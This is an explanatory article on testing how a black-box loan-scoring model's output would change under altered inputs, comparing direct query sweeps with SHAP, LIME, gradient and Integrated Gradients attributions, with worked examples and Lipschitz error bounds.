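# Answering what-if questions about a black-box model by querying it instead of explaining it

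## What-if questions about a black-box model

What-if questions about a machine-learning model concern how its output would change if its input were different. For example, a bank's model uses a few facts about a loan applicant to give her a score between 0 and 1. The bank lends to applicants who score at least 0.50, and it has just refused her because she scored 0.42. She might ask whether her income affects the score, whether it would have to go up or down to raise the score, and which changes would get the loan approved. A model fitted to past loans may not give a higher score for a higher income, even though one would expect it to.

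A bank can answer a customer's what-if questions about its model by computing an explanation, usually a list of scores for how much each fact about her contributed, and reading the answers off the list. Or it can change her income in the input and run the model again. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) argued in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the second method can work better than the first, and they also gave a precise way to state the questions.

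### Queries, and what their answers are about

A query runs the model once on a chosen input and returns only the output. A black-box model is one that people can query but whose internals they either cannot see or choose not to use. The applicant cannot see them. The bank's engineers may have access to every parameter and still treat the model as a black box, because inspecting a million parameters would not answer her questions any faster than querying the model.

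The model is a function $f$ that takes a list of features $x = (x_1, \dots, x_p)$ and returns a number $f(x)$. A feature can be an income, a debt or the brightness of one pixel. Some systems return only a decision, such as approved or refused. A query can then show whether the decision flips, but not how close it came to flipping.

Counterfactual model behaviour is what a model outputs on altered versions of a given input. It is a fact about the model, and it differs from what would happen in the world if the person described by the input changed. If a loan applicant got a raise, her savings and debts would probably change too, but a query that alters only the income figure leaves them as they were. A higher score from the model also doesn't make her more likely to repay.

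A query can correctly describe a model's behavior and still be useless for predicting the effect of a real change. *Explainable AI needs formalization* collects results on suppressor variables, features that have no statistical association with what a model predicts but can still improve its predictions by cancelling noise in another feature. Suppose the loan form asks for December pay and, separately, for the Christmas bonus included in it, and only regular pay bears on repayment. A good model will subtract the bonus from December pay. If the query raises the bonus but leaves December pay the same, the score falls. When an applicant actually receives a larger bonus, both entries rise and the score doesn't change.

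Reading an explanation does not avoid this problem. The same article lists SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients, the plain gradient and counterfactual explanations among the methods that give suppressors non-zero importance.

### Four ways of scoring features

Those four are the attribution methods that matter most for the comparison with querying. An attribution method gives each input feature a score for its contribution to one output. To see what the scores look like, suppose the bank's model is simple enough to write down:

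$$f = 0.2 + 0.01 \times \text{income} - 0.005 \times \text{debt},$$

with both amounts in thousands. The applicant earns 30 and owes 16, which gives 0.42.

The gradient is the simplest of the four. It is the slope of the output at the applicant's own input:

$$\phi_j = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x).$$

Here that is 0.01 for income and −0.005 for debt. For image classifiers, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) computed the gradient of a class score for every pixel with a single backward pass through the network. A textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), gives the usual reading: a large gradient marks a pixel where a small change would most change the prediction. The word "small" matters. The gradient describes the output right at the input, and the model may do something else a short distance away. It also needs access to the model's derivatives, which a query in the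 strict sense does not return, though two queries close together give an estimate of the slope. (An appendix of *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* counts a richer kind of query, one that returns the gradient along with the output.)

LIME works from queries alone. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first recast the input as a row of on/off switches: words present or absent, patches of an image left alone or greyed out. Their algorithm flips switches at random, queries the model on each altered input, and fits a linear model to the outputs, with nearby inputs counting for more:

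$$\hat w = \arg\min_{w} \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - w \cdot z'\bigr)^2 + \Omega(w).$$

In this formula $z$ is an altered input, $z'$ is its row of switches, $\pi_x(z)$ is a weight that shrinks with distance from $x$, and $\Omega$ is a penalty that keeps the list of non-zero weights short. The score of feature $j$ is its fitted weight $\hat w_j$. With 5,000 samples, explaining a prediction of a random forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining one from the Inception image network took around ten minutes. So LIME already runs many what-if queries, but it returns only the slopes of a straight-line fit to the answers and discards the answers themselves.

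SHAP borrows from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among the players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treated features as the players. Begin with none of the applicant's features known, reveal them one at a time, and note how far the expected output moves when feature $j$ comes in. Then average that movement over every possible order:

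$$\phi_j = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu} \sum_{S \subseteq [p] \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!} \Bigl( f(x_{S \cup \{j\}}, X_{\text{rest}}) - f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}}) \Bigr).$$

Here $[p]$ is the full set of features and $S$ is the set already revealed. The features still hidden take stand-in values $X_{\text{rest}}$ from a distribution $\mu$. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse this version, in which the stand-ins don't depend on what is already known about the applicant. Lundberg and Lee's definition uses a conditional expectation, so the stand-ins come from people who match her on the revealed features. As one way of approximating this, they assume the features are independent, which gives the simpler version. The number of possible sets $S$ doubles with every added feature, so practical implementations sample the sets or use shortcuts.

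Integrated Gradients starts from a weakness of the plain gradient. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-feature example in which the output climbs from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At an input of 2 the gradient is 0, although the output is a full point higher than it was at 0. Their remedy is to pick a reference input $x'$, move in a straight line from there to the actual input, and add up the gradient on the way:

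$$\phi_j = (x_j - x'_j) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)\, d\alpha.$$

In the example, half the path from 0 to 2 has slope 1 and half has slope 0, so the integral is ½ and the score is 2 × ½ = 1. The method needs between 20 and 300 gradient computations per input.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients can give different scores even for a tiny model. Sundararajan and colleagues take a model that outputs the smaller of two features, with input (1, 3) and reference (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives the first feature the full score of 1, because that feature is always the smaller one along the straight path from reference to input. The Shapley calculation gives each feature ½, because the output rises only when the second feature is added, and either feature can be second. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

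### The baseline

Both methods measure contributions against a baseline, which is a reference input or a distribution of inputs with which the applicant's case is compared. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that a baseline is needed because people assign blame to a cause by imagining it absent. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) describes the baseline as an uninformative input, such as a black image, to which the model assigns a score near zero.

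Loan data has no equivalent of the black image used as a neutral baseline for image models. Zero income is highly informative, so a bank would more likely compare an applicant with other people, and it has to decide which people. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that a feature's SHAP score is its coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. Integrated Gradients, averaged over the same baseline, gives the same number. Suppose the average applicant earns 40 and owes 10, and the average refused applicant earns 24 and owes 18.

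| Method and baseline | Income | Debt | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (no baseline) | 0.01 | −0.005 | no set meaning |
| SHAP, all applicants | −0.10 | −0.03 | −0.13 |
| SHAP, refused applicants | +0.06 | +0.01 | +0.07 |

Her income has a negative SHAP score in the second row and a positive one in the third. The model is the same in both rows, and each extra thousand of income still adds 0.01 to her score. Both SHAP scores are correct, but they measure how her income has moved her score away from that of a comparison group, not what a raise would do. Someone could easily misread the −0.10 as meaning that income lowers the score and that she should earn less.

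### Completeness and linearity

The last column of the table hints at a property that SHAP and Integrated Gradients share. The average score among all applicants is 0.55, and 0.42 − 0.55 is −0.13. Among refused applicants the average is 0.35, and 0.42 − 0.35 is +0.07. An attribution method is complete if its scores always sum in this way to the output minus the average baseline output:

$$\sum_{j} \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu} f(X).$$

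Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, for a single reference input. Lundberg and Lee call the matching property local accuracy. The gradient lacks it, and in general LIME does too. According to Lundberg and Lee, LIME with its usual settings violates local accuracy, a further property they call consistency, or both.

Bilodeau and colleagues call a method linear if, for any model that is a sum of one-feature functions, $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$, it scores each feature using only that feature's own function. The toy loan model is such a sum. The linearity axiom in Sundararajan and colleagues instead requires that the scores for a weighted sum of two networks be the same weighted sum of their separate scores. Together with their axiom that a feature the model never uses scores zero, this implies Bilodeau and colleagues' narrower property, because every function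 in the sum except $f_j$ contributes nothing to the score of feature $j$.

Put the two properties together and a sum of one-feature functions leaves a method no freedom at all. The score of feature $j$ has to be

$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}\, f_j(X_j),$$

the value of its own function at the applicant's figure less the average of that function over the baseline. The slope at her figure does not appear in the formula. Nor does the value of the function at 31 or 35 thousand, except as one of many values in the average. Her questions were about exactly those values.

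### Stating the questions precisely

"Does income matter?" has no answer until someone fixes how far the income may move and how much movement in the score would count. Write $g(t)$ for the model's output when feature $j$ takes the value $t$ and every other feature stays as it is. Let $\delta$ be the distance examined on either side of the present value, and $\varepsilon$ the smallest output change that counts. The sensitivity question then asks whether

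$$|g(t) - f(x)| \ge \varepsilon \quad \text{for some } t \text{ between } x_j - \delta \text{ and } x_j + \delta.$$

Bilodeau and colleagues pose this as a question about spurious features, where the standard example is an image classifier that may be relying on a watermark. (Their Definition 3.8 omits the subtraction of $f(x)$, while their Proposition 3.5 includes it.) The applicant is 0.08 short of approval, so 0.08 is a sensible $\varepsilon$ for her. If her income can change by up to 10 thousand, the toy model's output moves by up to 0.10, so the answer is yes. If it can change by only 5 thousand, the output moves by at most 0.05, so the answer is no. Both answers are correct, so a report that income "matters" is hard to check unless it gives both the allowed change in income and $\varepsilon$.

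The direction question asks whether raising the feature increases the output more, on average, than lowering it. With values spread evenly over the range, that is

$$\frac{1}{\delta}\int_{x_j}^{x_j+\delta} g(t)\,dt \;>\; \frac{1}{\delta}\int_{x_j-\delta}^{x_j} g(t)\,dt.$$

For the applicant, with $\delta$ at 10 thousand, the left side is 0.47 and the right side is 0.37, so her income should go up. Because the comparison is between averages, the answer could still be "up" for a less regular model whose output dipped just above her present income and climbed steeply later.

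Bilodeau and colleagues call this task recourse. In its fuller sense, which fits her third question better, recourse is a change a person can make to their own features that leads the model to give the desired decision. A direction is only part of that. In the toy model, she reaches 0.50 by earning 38 thousand, by clearing her debt, or by earning 34 thousand and halving her debt to 8 thousand, provided those inputs are in her reachable set, which is all the inputs she could attain from her current situation.

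### From a question to a test

Without a formula to work from, anyone asking a what-if question about a black-box model has to infer the answer from limited evidence and may get it wrong. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore treat each question as a hypothesis test. For the sensitivity question, the null hypothesis is that the output stays constant as the feature moves through its range, and the alternative is that it changes by at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere. The test uses either attribution scores or the outputs of $n$ queries as evidence and returns "effect" or "no effect".

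A model whose output changes by less than $\varepsilon$, but not by zero, satisfies neither hypothesis. The toy model with a 5-thousand range is an example, because its change of 0.05 is more than zero but less than 0.08. Either report is acceptable in such cases, and the test's error rates don't cover them.

Two rates describe how good a test is:

$$\text{detection rate} = \min_{f \text{ with an effect}} \Pr(\text{test reports an effect}),$$

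$$\text{correct-clearance rate} = \min_{f \text{ with no effect}} \Pr(\text{test reports none}).$$

The minimum runs over all the models that the black box might contain, so each rate is a worst case. Statisticians call the two rates sensitivity and specificity. The first is easy to confuse with Sundararajan and colleagues' Sensitivity axiom, which requires a non-zero score for a feature if the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and have different outputs. The direction question takes the same form, with "raising it does better" in place of "an effect".

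A test that ignores the evidence and reports an effect with probability $q$ is correct with probability $q$ on every model with an effect and $1 - q$ on every model without one. These two rates sum to 1 for any $q$. A sum above 1 therefore shows that the test uses information about the model, and a perfect test reaches 2. The sum can also fall below 1. A test that relies on a misleading signal may always fail on one model with an effect and on another without one, which makes both worst-case rates 0.

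Plain accuracy would be a more familiar measure, but a test can score well on it without detecting anything. If nine features in ten have no effect, a test that always reports "no effect" is right 90% of the time, with a detection rate of 0 and a correct-clearance rate of 1. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise note that in their own experiments, random guessing can score above one half because the data is unbalanced.

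### Where the proposal to query came from

People were altering inputs and re-running models long before this framework existed. LIME does it thousands of times to build each explanation. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a 2015 procedure that checks an explanation by varying the highest-scoring pixels of an image and measuring how far the class score drops. Bilodeau, Jaques, Pang Wei Koh and Been Kim, who worked at the University of Toronto, the University of Washington and Google, proposed dropping the explanation and using the queries to answer the what-if question directly. They call this approach "brute-force".

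Bilodeau and colleagues posted the preprint on 22 December 2022 and last revised it on 7 January 2024. According to the MEDLINE record, the paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* two days later. Its title refers to the negative half of the work, a theorem that complete and linear attribution scores can do no better than a coin flip. The shorter, positive half uses a sweep, a set of queries that gives one feature a series of values while all the others stay fixed, and reports an effect if the output changes. The number of queries needed depends on how abruptly the output can change between values. The theory expresses this through the Lipschitz constant $L$, an upper limit on the change in output per unit of change in the input.

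## Testing one feature with a sweep

A sweep tests one feature in four steps:

1. Fix the question: the input $x$, the feature $j$, the distance $\delta$ to examine on either side of its present value, and the smallest output change $\varepsilon$ that counts.
2. Choose $m$ values for the feature within that range.
3. Make $m$ copies of the input, each with a different one of those values, and query the model once per copy.
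4. Compare the outputs with each other or with $f(x)$, depending on the question.

The order matters, because an analyst who picks $\varepsilon$ after seeing the outputs can make almost any feature look important or unimportant.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau and colleagues use a simple sweep to find the correct answers they judge attribution scores against. They make 20 copies of an input and space the feature's values evenly across an interval that extends 10% of its observed range on either side of its present value. For the direction question, they compare the mean output of the copies above the present value with the mean output of those below. For the sensitivity question, they take the variance of all 20 outputs and report an effect if it exceeds a cut-off at the 80th percentile. Narrower sweeps caused floating-point problems, because rounding errors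 can be as large as the real differences between outputs when the copies are nearly identical.

### Twenty loan scores

Suppose the bank replaces its simple formula with a neural network, which also gives the applicant 0.420. She owes 16 thousand and wants to know whether her debt affects the score. Debts in the bank's data run from 0 to 25 thousand, so 10% of the range is 2.5 thousand and the sweep covers debts from 13.5 to 18.5 thousand. The bank divides this into 20 cells, each $250 wide, and queries the midpoint of each cell. These are the invented results, with debts in thousands:

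| Distance from 16 | Lower debt | Score | Higher debt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 15.875 | 0.419 | 16.125 | 0.421 |
| 0.375 | 15.625 | 0.418 | 16.375 | 0.421 |
| 0.625 | 15.375 | 0.418 | 16.625 | 0.420 |
| 0.875 | 15.125 | 0.420 | 16.875 | 0.419 |
| 1.125 | 14.875 | 0.423 | 17.125 | 0.417 |
| 1.375 | 14.625 | 0.426 | 17.375 | 0.415 |
| 1.625 | 14.375 | 0.428 | 17.625 | 0.414 |
| 1.875 | 14.125 | 0.430 | 17.875 | 0.412 |
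| 2.125 | 13.875 | 0.431 | 18.125 | 0.411 |
| 2.375 | 13.625 | 0.432 | 18.375 | 0.410 |
| Mean | | 0.4245 | | 0.4160 |

The mean score is higher at debts below her present one, so her debt should go down. But right around her present debt, the score rises with debt, from 0.419 at 15.875 thousand to 0.421 at 16.125 thousand, so someone who relied on the gradient there would advise her to borrow more.

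The variance of the 20 scores, which measures sensitivity, is 0.00004, equivalent to a standard deviation of 0.006. The largest change from 0.420 is 0.012, at a debt of 13.625 thousand, which is far less than the 0.08 she needs for approval.

Two sweeps can have about the same variance but different largest changes. If 19 copies scored 0.420 and one scored 0.500, the standard deviation would be about 0.017, and one copy would get the loan. If ten copies scored 0.403 and ten scored 0.437, the standard deviation would still be about 0.017, but the bank would refuse them all. A standard deviation of at least $\varepsilon$ guarantees that some output differs from $f(x)$ by at least $\varepsilon$, but a smaller one doesn't rule out such a change. A percentile cut-off is also relative, so some features will exceed it even if none of them moves the output much. The largest change is therefore the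 better measure for an applicant with a particular $\varepsilon$ in mind.

### What finitely many queries prove

The table covers 20 debt amounts, but the applicant could owe any amount in between. The bank needs the Lipschitz constant $L$ to conclude anything about the model's output at those amounts.

Every debt in the range lies in one of the $m$ cells. The range is $2\delta$ wide, so each cell is $2\delta/m$ wide and no debt is more than $\delta/m$ from the midpoint of its cell. Over that distance the output can move by at most $L\delta/m$. If $t_1, \dots, t_m$ are the midpoints, then for every $t$ in the range

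$$|g(t) - f(x)| \;\le\; \max_i |g(t_i) - f(x)| + \frac{L\delta}{m}.$$

The last term is the margin by which an unseen change can exceed the largest observed one. It equals $Lw/(2m)$, where $w = 2\delta$ is the full width of the range. Suppose the bank knows that its model's score moves by at most 0.04 per $1,000 of debt. With a $5,000 range and 20 queries, the margin is 0.04 × 5 / 40 = 0.005. The largest observed change was 0.012, so no debt level in the range changes her score by more than 0.017.

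That answers her question, since 0.017 is far below 0.08. If she had asked about changes of 0.010, the answer would have been the opposite, because the table contains a change of 0.012. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.015 lies between the observed change of 0.012 and the bound of 0.017, so the bank would have to query more. It could do this efficiently by splitting every cell into three. The old midpoints stay midpoints, so 40 new queries give 60 cells and a margin of 0.0017.

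The answer about direction also needs an error margin, because the question was about averages over all debts on each side and the table averages only ten. Within a cell, the average distance from the midpoint is a quarter of the cell's width, so each half's mean can be off by at most 0.04 × 0.25 / 4 = 0.0025. The difference between the two means can be off by twice that, 0.005. The observed difference is 0.0085, so lowering the debt does give the higher average.

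Even spacing is the best plan if nothing is known about the model except $L$. Nesterov (2012), in *Intrinsic complexity of Black-Box Optimization*, proves this for the related problem of finding a function's minimum. He imagines an opponent who answers every query with 0 and chooses the function afterwards. With 20 cells and at most 19 queries, at least one cell contains no query. The opponent can put a dip there as deep as $L$ allows, which is $L$ times half the cell's width. Clever placement doesn't help, because every answer is 0 no matter which cell contains the dip.

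Most models are easier than the worst case, and the bank can often stop early. The Piyavskii–Shubert algorithm from 1972, analysed in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates* (2021), searches for a maximum when $L$ is known. It uses the outputs so far to work out how high the function could still go at each point, then queries the point where that limit is highest. Between two queried values a distance $d$ apart, the output can't rise above the average of their outputs plus $Ld/2$, or fall below that average minus $Ld/2$.

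For the applicant, two new queries would have been enough. Suppose the bank queries only the ends of her debt range and gets 0.432 at 13.5 thousand and 0.410 at 18.5 thousand. The score must then lie between 0.376 and 0.476 for debts from 13.5 to 16 thousand, and between 0.365 and 0.465 for debts from 16 to 18.5 thousand. No debt in the range can change her score by more than 0.056, so the bank can rule out a change of 0.08. The other 18 queries tighten this limit more than her case required.

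### Where L can come from

All of this depends on the 0.04, so the bank needs a way to get that number. *Batch Bayesian Optimization via Local Penalization* (2015) proves that the gradient's largest magnitude in a region is a valid Lipschitz constant for that region. A sweep changes only one feature, so it needs only the steepest slope in that feature's direction.

For some models, you can calculate that slope from the formula. In the linear loan model, it was 0.005 per thousand of debt everywhere. A logistic regression passes a weighted sum through an S-shaped curve whose slope never exceeds ¼, so its $L$ for a feature is at most a quarter of the absolute value of that feature's coefficient. For a coefficient of −0.16 per thousand of debt, $L$ is at most 0.04.

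A useful bound is harder to find for neural networks. A simple one multiplies together the most that each layer can stretch its input, and the product can be enormous. For one network in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025), this naive bound was about 3.07 × 10¹⁰. With that value of $L$, reducing the margin to 0.005 over a range one unit wide would take about three trillion queries. The paper's algorithms instead compute certified bounds for a small region around a chosen input. As the region shrinks, these bounds fall by many orders of magnitude and approach the size of the gradient at the centre, which no valid bound can go below.

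For small networks built from straight-line pieces, the constant can be computed exactly. The algorithm in *ExLipBaB* (2026) took six minutes to find that one such network, trained on tabular data, had a constant of 4.23 over all inputs. For inputs between −0.1 and 0.1 in every feature, it took 5.1 seconds and found a constant of 3.32. The bank doesn't need a limit that covers applicants who owe a million, so it can also restrict the range of inputs. It should choose the program carefully, because in one comparison a variant of the established LipSDP method returned a "bound" below the true constant, and a margin computed from that could be too small.

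Networks usually receive rescaled inputs, so the bank also has to convert the units. If it divides debts by 25 thousand before passing them to the network, and the constant is 1 per rescaled unit, then $L$ is 1/25, or 0.04 per thousand.

These methods require the model's formula or parameters, so the bank can use them but the applicant can't. If the bank computes a constant that covers every applicant, it needs to do so only once for each version of the model, and can then treat the model as a black box again.

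If the model is monotone, the sensitivity question can be answered without $L$. When the score can only fall as debt rises, every score in the range lies between the scores at its two ends, so two queries are enough. But someone has to know that the model is monotone, for example because the engineers built it that way. Queries can show that a model isn't monotone, as the dip just below 16 thousand does here, but no finite number of them can show that it is monotone for every debt. Assuming monotonicity isn't safe either. *The What-If Tool* (2019), which describes a program for probing models interactively, shows a neural network that predicts high incomes from census data. The network rated a high income as more likely when capital gains were zero or large than when they were small.

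### Estimating L from the sweep

Reading $L$ off the table is not a reliable substitute for the steps above. Neighbouring scores never differ by more than 0.003 across $250. This suggests an $L$ of 0.012 per thousand dollars, which would give a margin of 0.0015 and a largest possible change of 0.0135.

The argument is circular because the margin is meant to cover what the model does between queries, but the estimate assumes that the score changes no more steeply there than it does from one query to the next. Suppose the score spikes to 0.500 at a debt of $14,250 and is back down at $14,125 and $14,375. The slope of that spike is almost 0.6 per thousand dollars, about fifty times the estimate. The bank would still see the same 20 scores, and it would tell her that no small change in her debt could get her the loan, even though paying off $1,750 would.

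*Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes* (2020) makes the same point with a periodic function. For any finite set of samples, some version of the function equals 1 at all of them, so without the Lipschitz constant, the samples imply nothing about the points in between. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) makes a statistical version of the argument. Because the constant is a maximum over the whole input space, an upper bound can't be estimated until every point has been sampled. Samples do support a lower confidence bound, which the paper proves converges to the true constant. But a sweep needs an upper bound, because the danger is using an $L$ that is too small.

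*Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) describes an algorithm that raises its estimate of the Lipschitz constant whenever it finds a steeper slope. The estimate becomes large enough after some finite number of steps, which is sufficient for a search that can keep running. But a bank that stops after 20 queries can't tell whether its estimate is large enough yet. It can still use the estimate to decide where to query next, as long as it doesn't present the resulting margin as a guarantee.

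### Models that jump

Many loan models have no finite $L$. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the debt is above 14.2 thousand, and its output changes abruptly when the result of a test changes. One cent of debt can then move the score as much as a thousand dollars, so there is no finite limit on the change in score per unit of debt. Random forests and boosted trees, which combine the outputs of many trees, behave the same way.

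*Ceteris-paribus Profiles*, a chapter of an online textbook, sweeps the age of a 47-year-old first-class Titanic passenger in two models that predict survival. The logistic regression gives a smooth curve that rises substantially as age drops below 20. The random forest's curve is uneven and rises substantially only below about 13.

For tree models, the bank should use the thresholds to choose its queries. The output is constant between neighbouring debt thresholds, so one query per interval is enough. If the trees split on debt at 14.2, 15 and 17.6 thousand within the applicant's range, there are four intervals. Her present score covers one, so three more queries give the exact answer. An evenly spaced sweep can miss an interval. For example, if two thresholds were at 14.15 and 14.35 thousand, none of the 20 queries in the table would fall between them.

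Reading the thresholds requires access to the trees, but someone without it can sometimes query every possible value instead. If the loan form records debt to the nearest $100, the applicant's range contains only 51 values, so 51 queries answer the question for any model. The same method works for a feature with a few categories. The Titanic chapter lists the forest's outputs for six values of the passenger's class, with crew roles counted as classes: 0.246 for first class (his own), 0.054 for second, 0.100 for third, 0.454 for deck crew, and just under 0.1 for engineering crew and for restaurant staff.

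### Earlier forms of the sweep

A ceteris paribus ("other things being equal") profile plots a model's output for one case as a single feature changes. *midr* (2025) gives it the same formula as $g(t)$. *Enabling Machine Learning Algorithms for Credit Scoring* (2021) draws these profiles for one customer, using a gradient-boosted model. Reading the plots by eye answers questions about direction and sensitivity. Raising either of two variables increases her predicted probability of default, while raising or lowering either of two others has little effect.

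In *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013), Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues drew one such curve for every case in a dataset and called the result an individual conditional expectation plot. They wanted to improve on the partial dependence plot, which shows only the average of the curves. In one simulation, the output rose with a feature for about half the cases and fell with it for the rest. The average was flat, so the feature wrongly appeared to have no effect.

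The same pattern appeared in a model of a depression trial, where the feature had two values, cognitive therapy and the drug paroxetine. Switching the treatment did not change the average prediction across 156 patients, but it changed individual patients' predicted depression scores by between −3 and +3 points, a range equal to almost 20% of the spread in the observed scores. A loan applicant has the same reason to ask for her own curve, because the bank's average curve could be flat even if hers is steep.

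Goldstein and colleagues also offer a centred version that subtracts each curve's output at a reference value. They prefer the feature's minimum or maximum as the reference because that makes the plot easier to read. If the reference is the applicant's current debt, the centred curve shows $g(t) - f(x)$, and the sensitivity question becomes whether the curve ever leaves the band between $-\varepsilon$ and $+\varepsilon$.

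These plots are still in use. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) shows one patient's curve in red against the curves of other patients and the average. *Gaussian perturbation interpretability for regression techniques to understand retrieval black-boxes* (2026) describes varying one input as the simplest possible experiment on a system, but warns that it becomes much less informative as the number of inputs grows.

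A plotted curve also looks more certain than it is, because the software joins the queried points with a line. The margin still applies between points, but its size depends on the widest gap. The Titanic chapter's software uses 101 evenly spaced values by default. Over debts from 0 to 25 thousand, they would be $250 apart, which gives the same margin of 0.005 as the table. But a package manual, *Ceteris Paribus Profiles*, lists quantiles as the default spacing, which puts more points where there are more people. If few applicants owed over 20 thousand, neighbouring points there might be $2,000 apart, and with the same $L$ the margin between them would be 0.04. An analyst who wants the guarantee can set the spacing to "uniform".

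## What attribution scores say about the same questions

A bank that already computes SHAP scores for every applicant could skip the sweeps if the scores answered the same questions. A model with one feature is enough to show why they may not. With a single feature, completeness fixes the score:

$$\phi = f(x) - \mathbb{E}\, f(X).$$

We measure the feature by its distance from the average, so an average applicant is at $x = 0$, and assume the baseline is symmetric around 0. Both terms, and therefore the score, are then 0 whether the model is $f(t) = t$, $f(t) = -t$, or $f(t) = 0$, which ignores the feature. So an applicant with a score of 0 can't tell from it whether raising the feature would help, hurt, or do nothing.

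Suppose a loan applicant earns 40 thousand, the average income in the data at two banks. One bank's model adds 0.01 to the score for each extra thousand of income, while the other's subtracts 0.01. SHAP gives her income an attribution of 0 at both banks, and so does Integrated Gradients if it averages over the same applicants. Querying each model once more, with her income at 41 thousand, would show her score rising by 0.01 at the first bank and falling by 0.01 at the second.

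### Bending the model far from the input

Few applicants are exactly average, but the same confusion can arise at any input and with any score whenever the model behaves differently at values the question doesn't cover.

Suppose the baseline spreads the feature evenly between −2 and 2, and the question concerns changes of up to 1 in either direction from $x = 0$. Let $b(t)$ be 0 between −1 and 1 and $|t| - 1$ elsewhere. Its average over the baseline is ¼. Adding $c \times b(t)$ to a model does not change its output for any input between −1 and 1, but raises the average output by $c/4$, so the score at 0 falls by $c/4$.

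| Model between −1 and 1 | Score, $c = 0$ | Score, $c = -4$ | Score, $c = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises: $f(t) = t$ | 0 | 1 | −5 |
| Falls: $f(t) = -t$ | 0 | 1 | −5 |
| Flat: $f(t) = 0$ | 0 | 1 | −5 |

The what-if questions have different answers for the three models, yet the numbers in each column are identical. An analyst who sees a score of 1 can't tell which model produced it.

The same trick works in general. Let $g$ be any behaviour within $\delta$ of the applicant's value $x_j$, continued as a flat line on both sides, and let $b$ be 0 within that range and rise in a straight line outside it. For the one-feature function $f_j = g + c\,b$, the score is

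$$\phi_j = g(x_j) - \mathbb{E}\,g(X_j) - c\,\mathbb{E}\,b(X_j).$$

To get any chosen score $s$, solve for the size of the bend:

$$c = \frac{g(x_j) - \mathbb{E}\,g(X_j) - s}{\mathbb{E}\,b(X_j)}.$$

This is the idea behind Theorem 3.3 of *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. The theorem also needs two assumptions. First, the class of possible models must include functions that do anything near the input and continue in straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks easily satisfy this. Second, the baseline must put some probability outside the range in question, because otherwise $\mathbb{E}\,b(X_j)$ is 0 and no bend outside the range can change the score. A bank that asks about debts from 13.5 to 18.5 thousand meets the second condition if its applicants owe anything from 0 to 25 thousand. For Integrated Gradients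 with a single reference input, the reference value must lie outside the range.

If the model has more features, make it a sum of one-feature functions and bend only $f_j$. Linearity keeps the scores of all the other features the same, so two models can have identical lists of scores even though one of them has an effect near $x_j$ and the other doesn't. A test that sees only the scores must then report an effect with the same probability $q$ on both. Its detection rate can't exceed $q$ and its correct-clearance rate can't exceed $1 - q$, so

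$$\text{detection rate} + \text{correct-clearance rate} \le 1.$$

A coin that lands on "effect" with probability $q$ does just as well. Letting the test also use the baseline and the applicant's data doesn't help, because both are the same for the two models.

The argument doesn't need a SHAP score as extreme as −5, which the bank's model can't produce because its loan scores stay between 0 and 1. Suppose debts are spread evenly from 0 to 25 thousand, and two models use only debt. Between 13.5 and 18.5 thousand, the first model's score falls steadily from 0.52 to 0.32, and the second's rises steadily from 0.32 to 0.52. Both give the applicant 0.42 at her debt of 16 thousand, and both average 0.42 within that range. If both also average 0.45 outside it, the overall average is 0.444, and her debt has a SHAP score of −0.024 in each. Yet she gets the loan by paying off 2 thousand under the first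 model and by borrowing 2 thousand more under the second.

### Very small changes

The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, because the gradient isn't complete. It depends only on the model's behaviour right at the input, so bends in the model's output further away don't affect it. In Propositions 3.5 and 3.6, Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient gives correct answers when the changes are small enough, while SHAP and Integrated Gradients can still fail. Asking about smaller changes doesn't help these two methods, because SHAP still compares the applicant with the whole baseline and Integrated Gradients still adds up slopes all the way from the reference input.

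How small is small enough depends on how sharply the model curves. Suppose the slope at the applicant's value is $s > 0$, and the slope changes by at most $M$ per unit of the feature. The average output above her value then exceeds the average below it by at least

$$s\delta - \frac{M\delta^2}{3},$$

which is positive for any $\delta$ below $3s/M$. The gradient is sure to give the right direction within that distance, and may be wrong beyond it.

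The sweep of the applicant's debt shows where this happens. At $16,000 the score was rising with debt, and if she can change her debt by up to $1,000 either way, the average score is higher above $16,000 than below it. If she can change it by up to $1,250, the two averages in the table are equal. For larger changes, lowering the debt is better, and the gradient has the wrong sign. She can't find the point where the sign becomes wrong from the gradient alone. She also needs either a limit on the curvature or more queries.

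### Reading direction from the sign

The sign of an attribution score doesn't reliably show whether raising a feature would raise the model's output. In a linear model, the score is the slope times the applicant's distance from the average, so its sign matches the slope for applicants above the average and is the opposite for those below it. With a symmetric baseline, advice to raise features with positive scores and lower those with negative ones would be wrong for half of all applicants.

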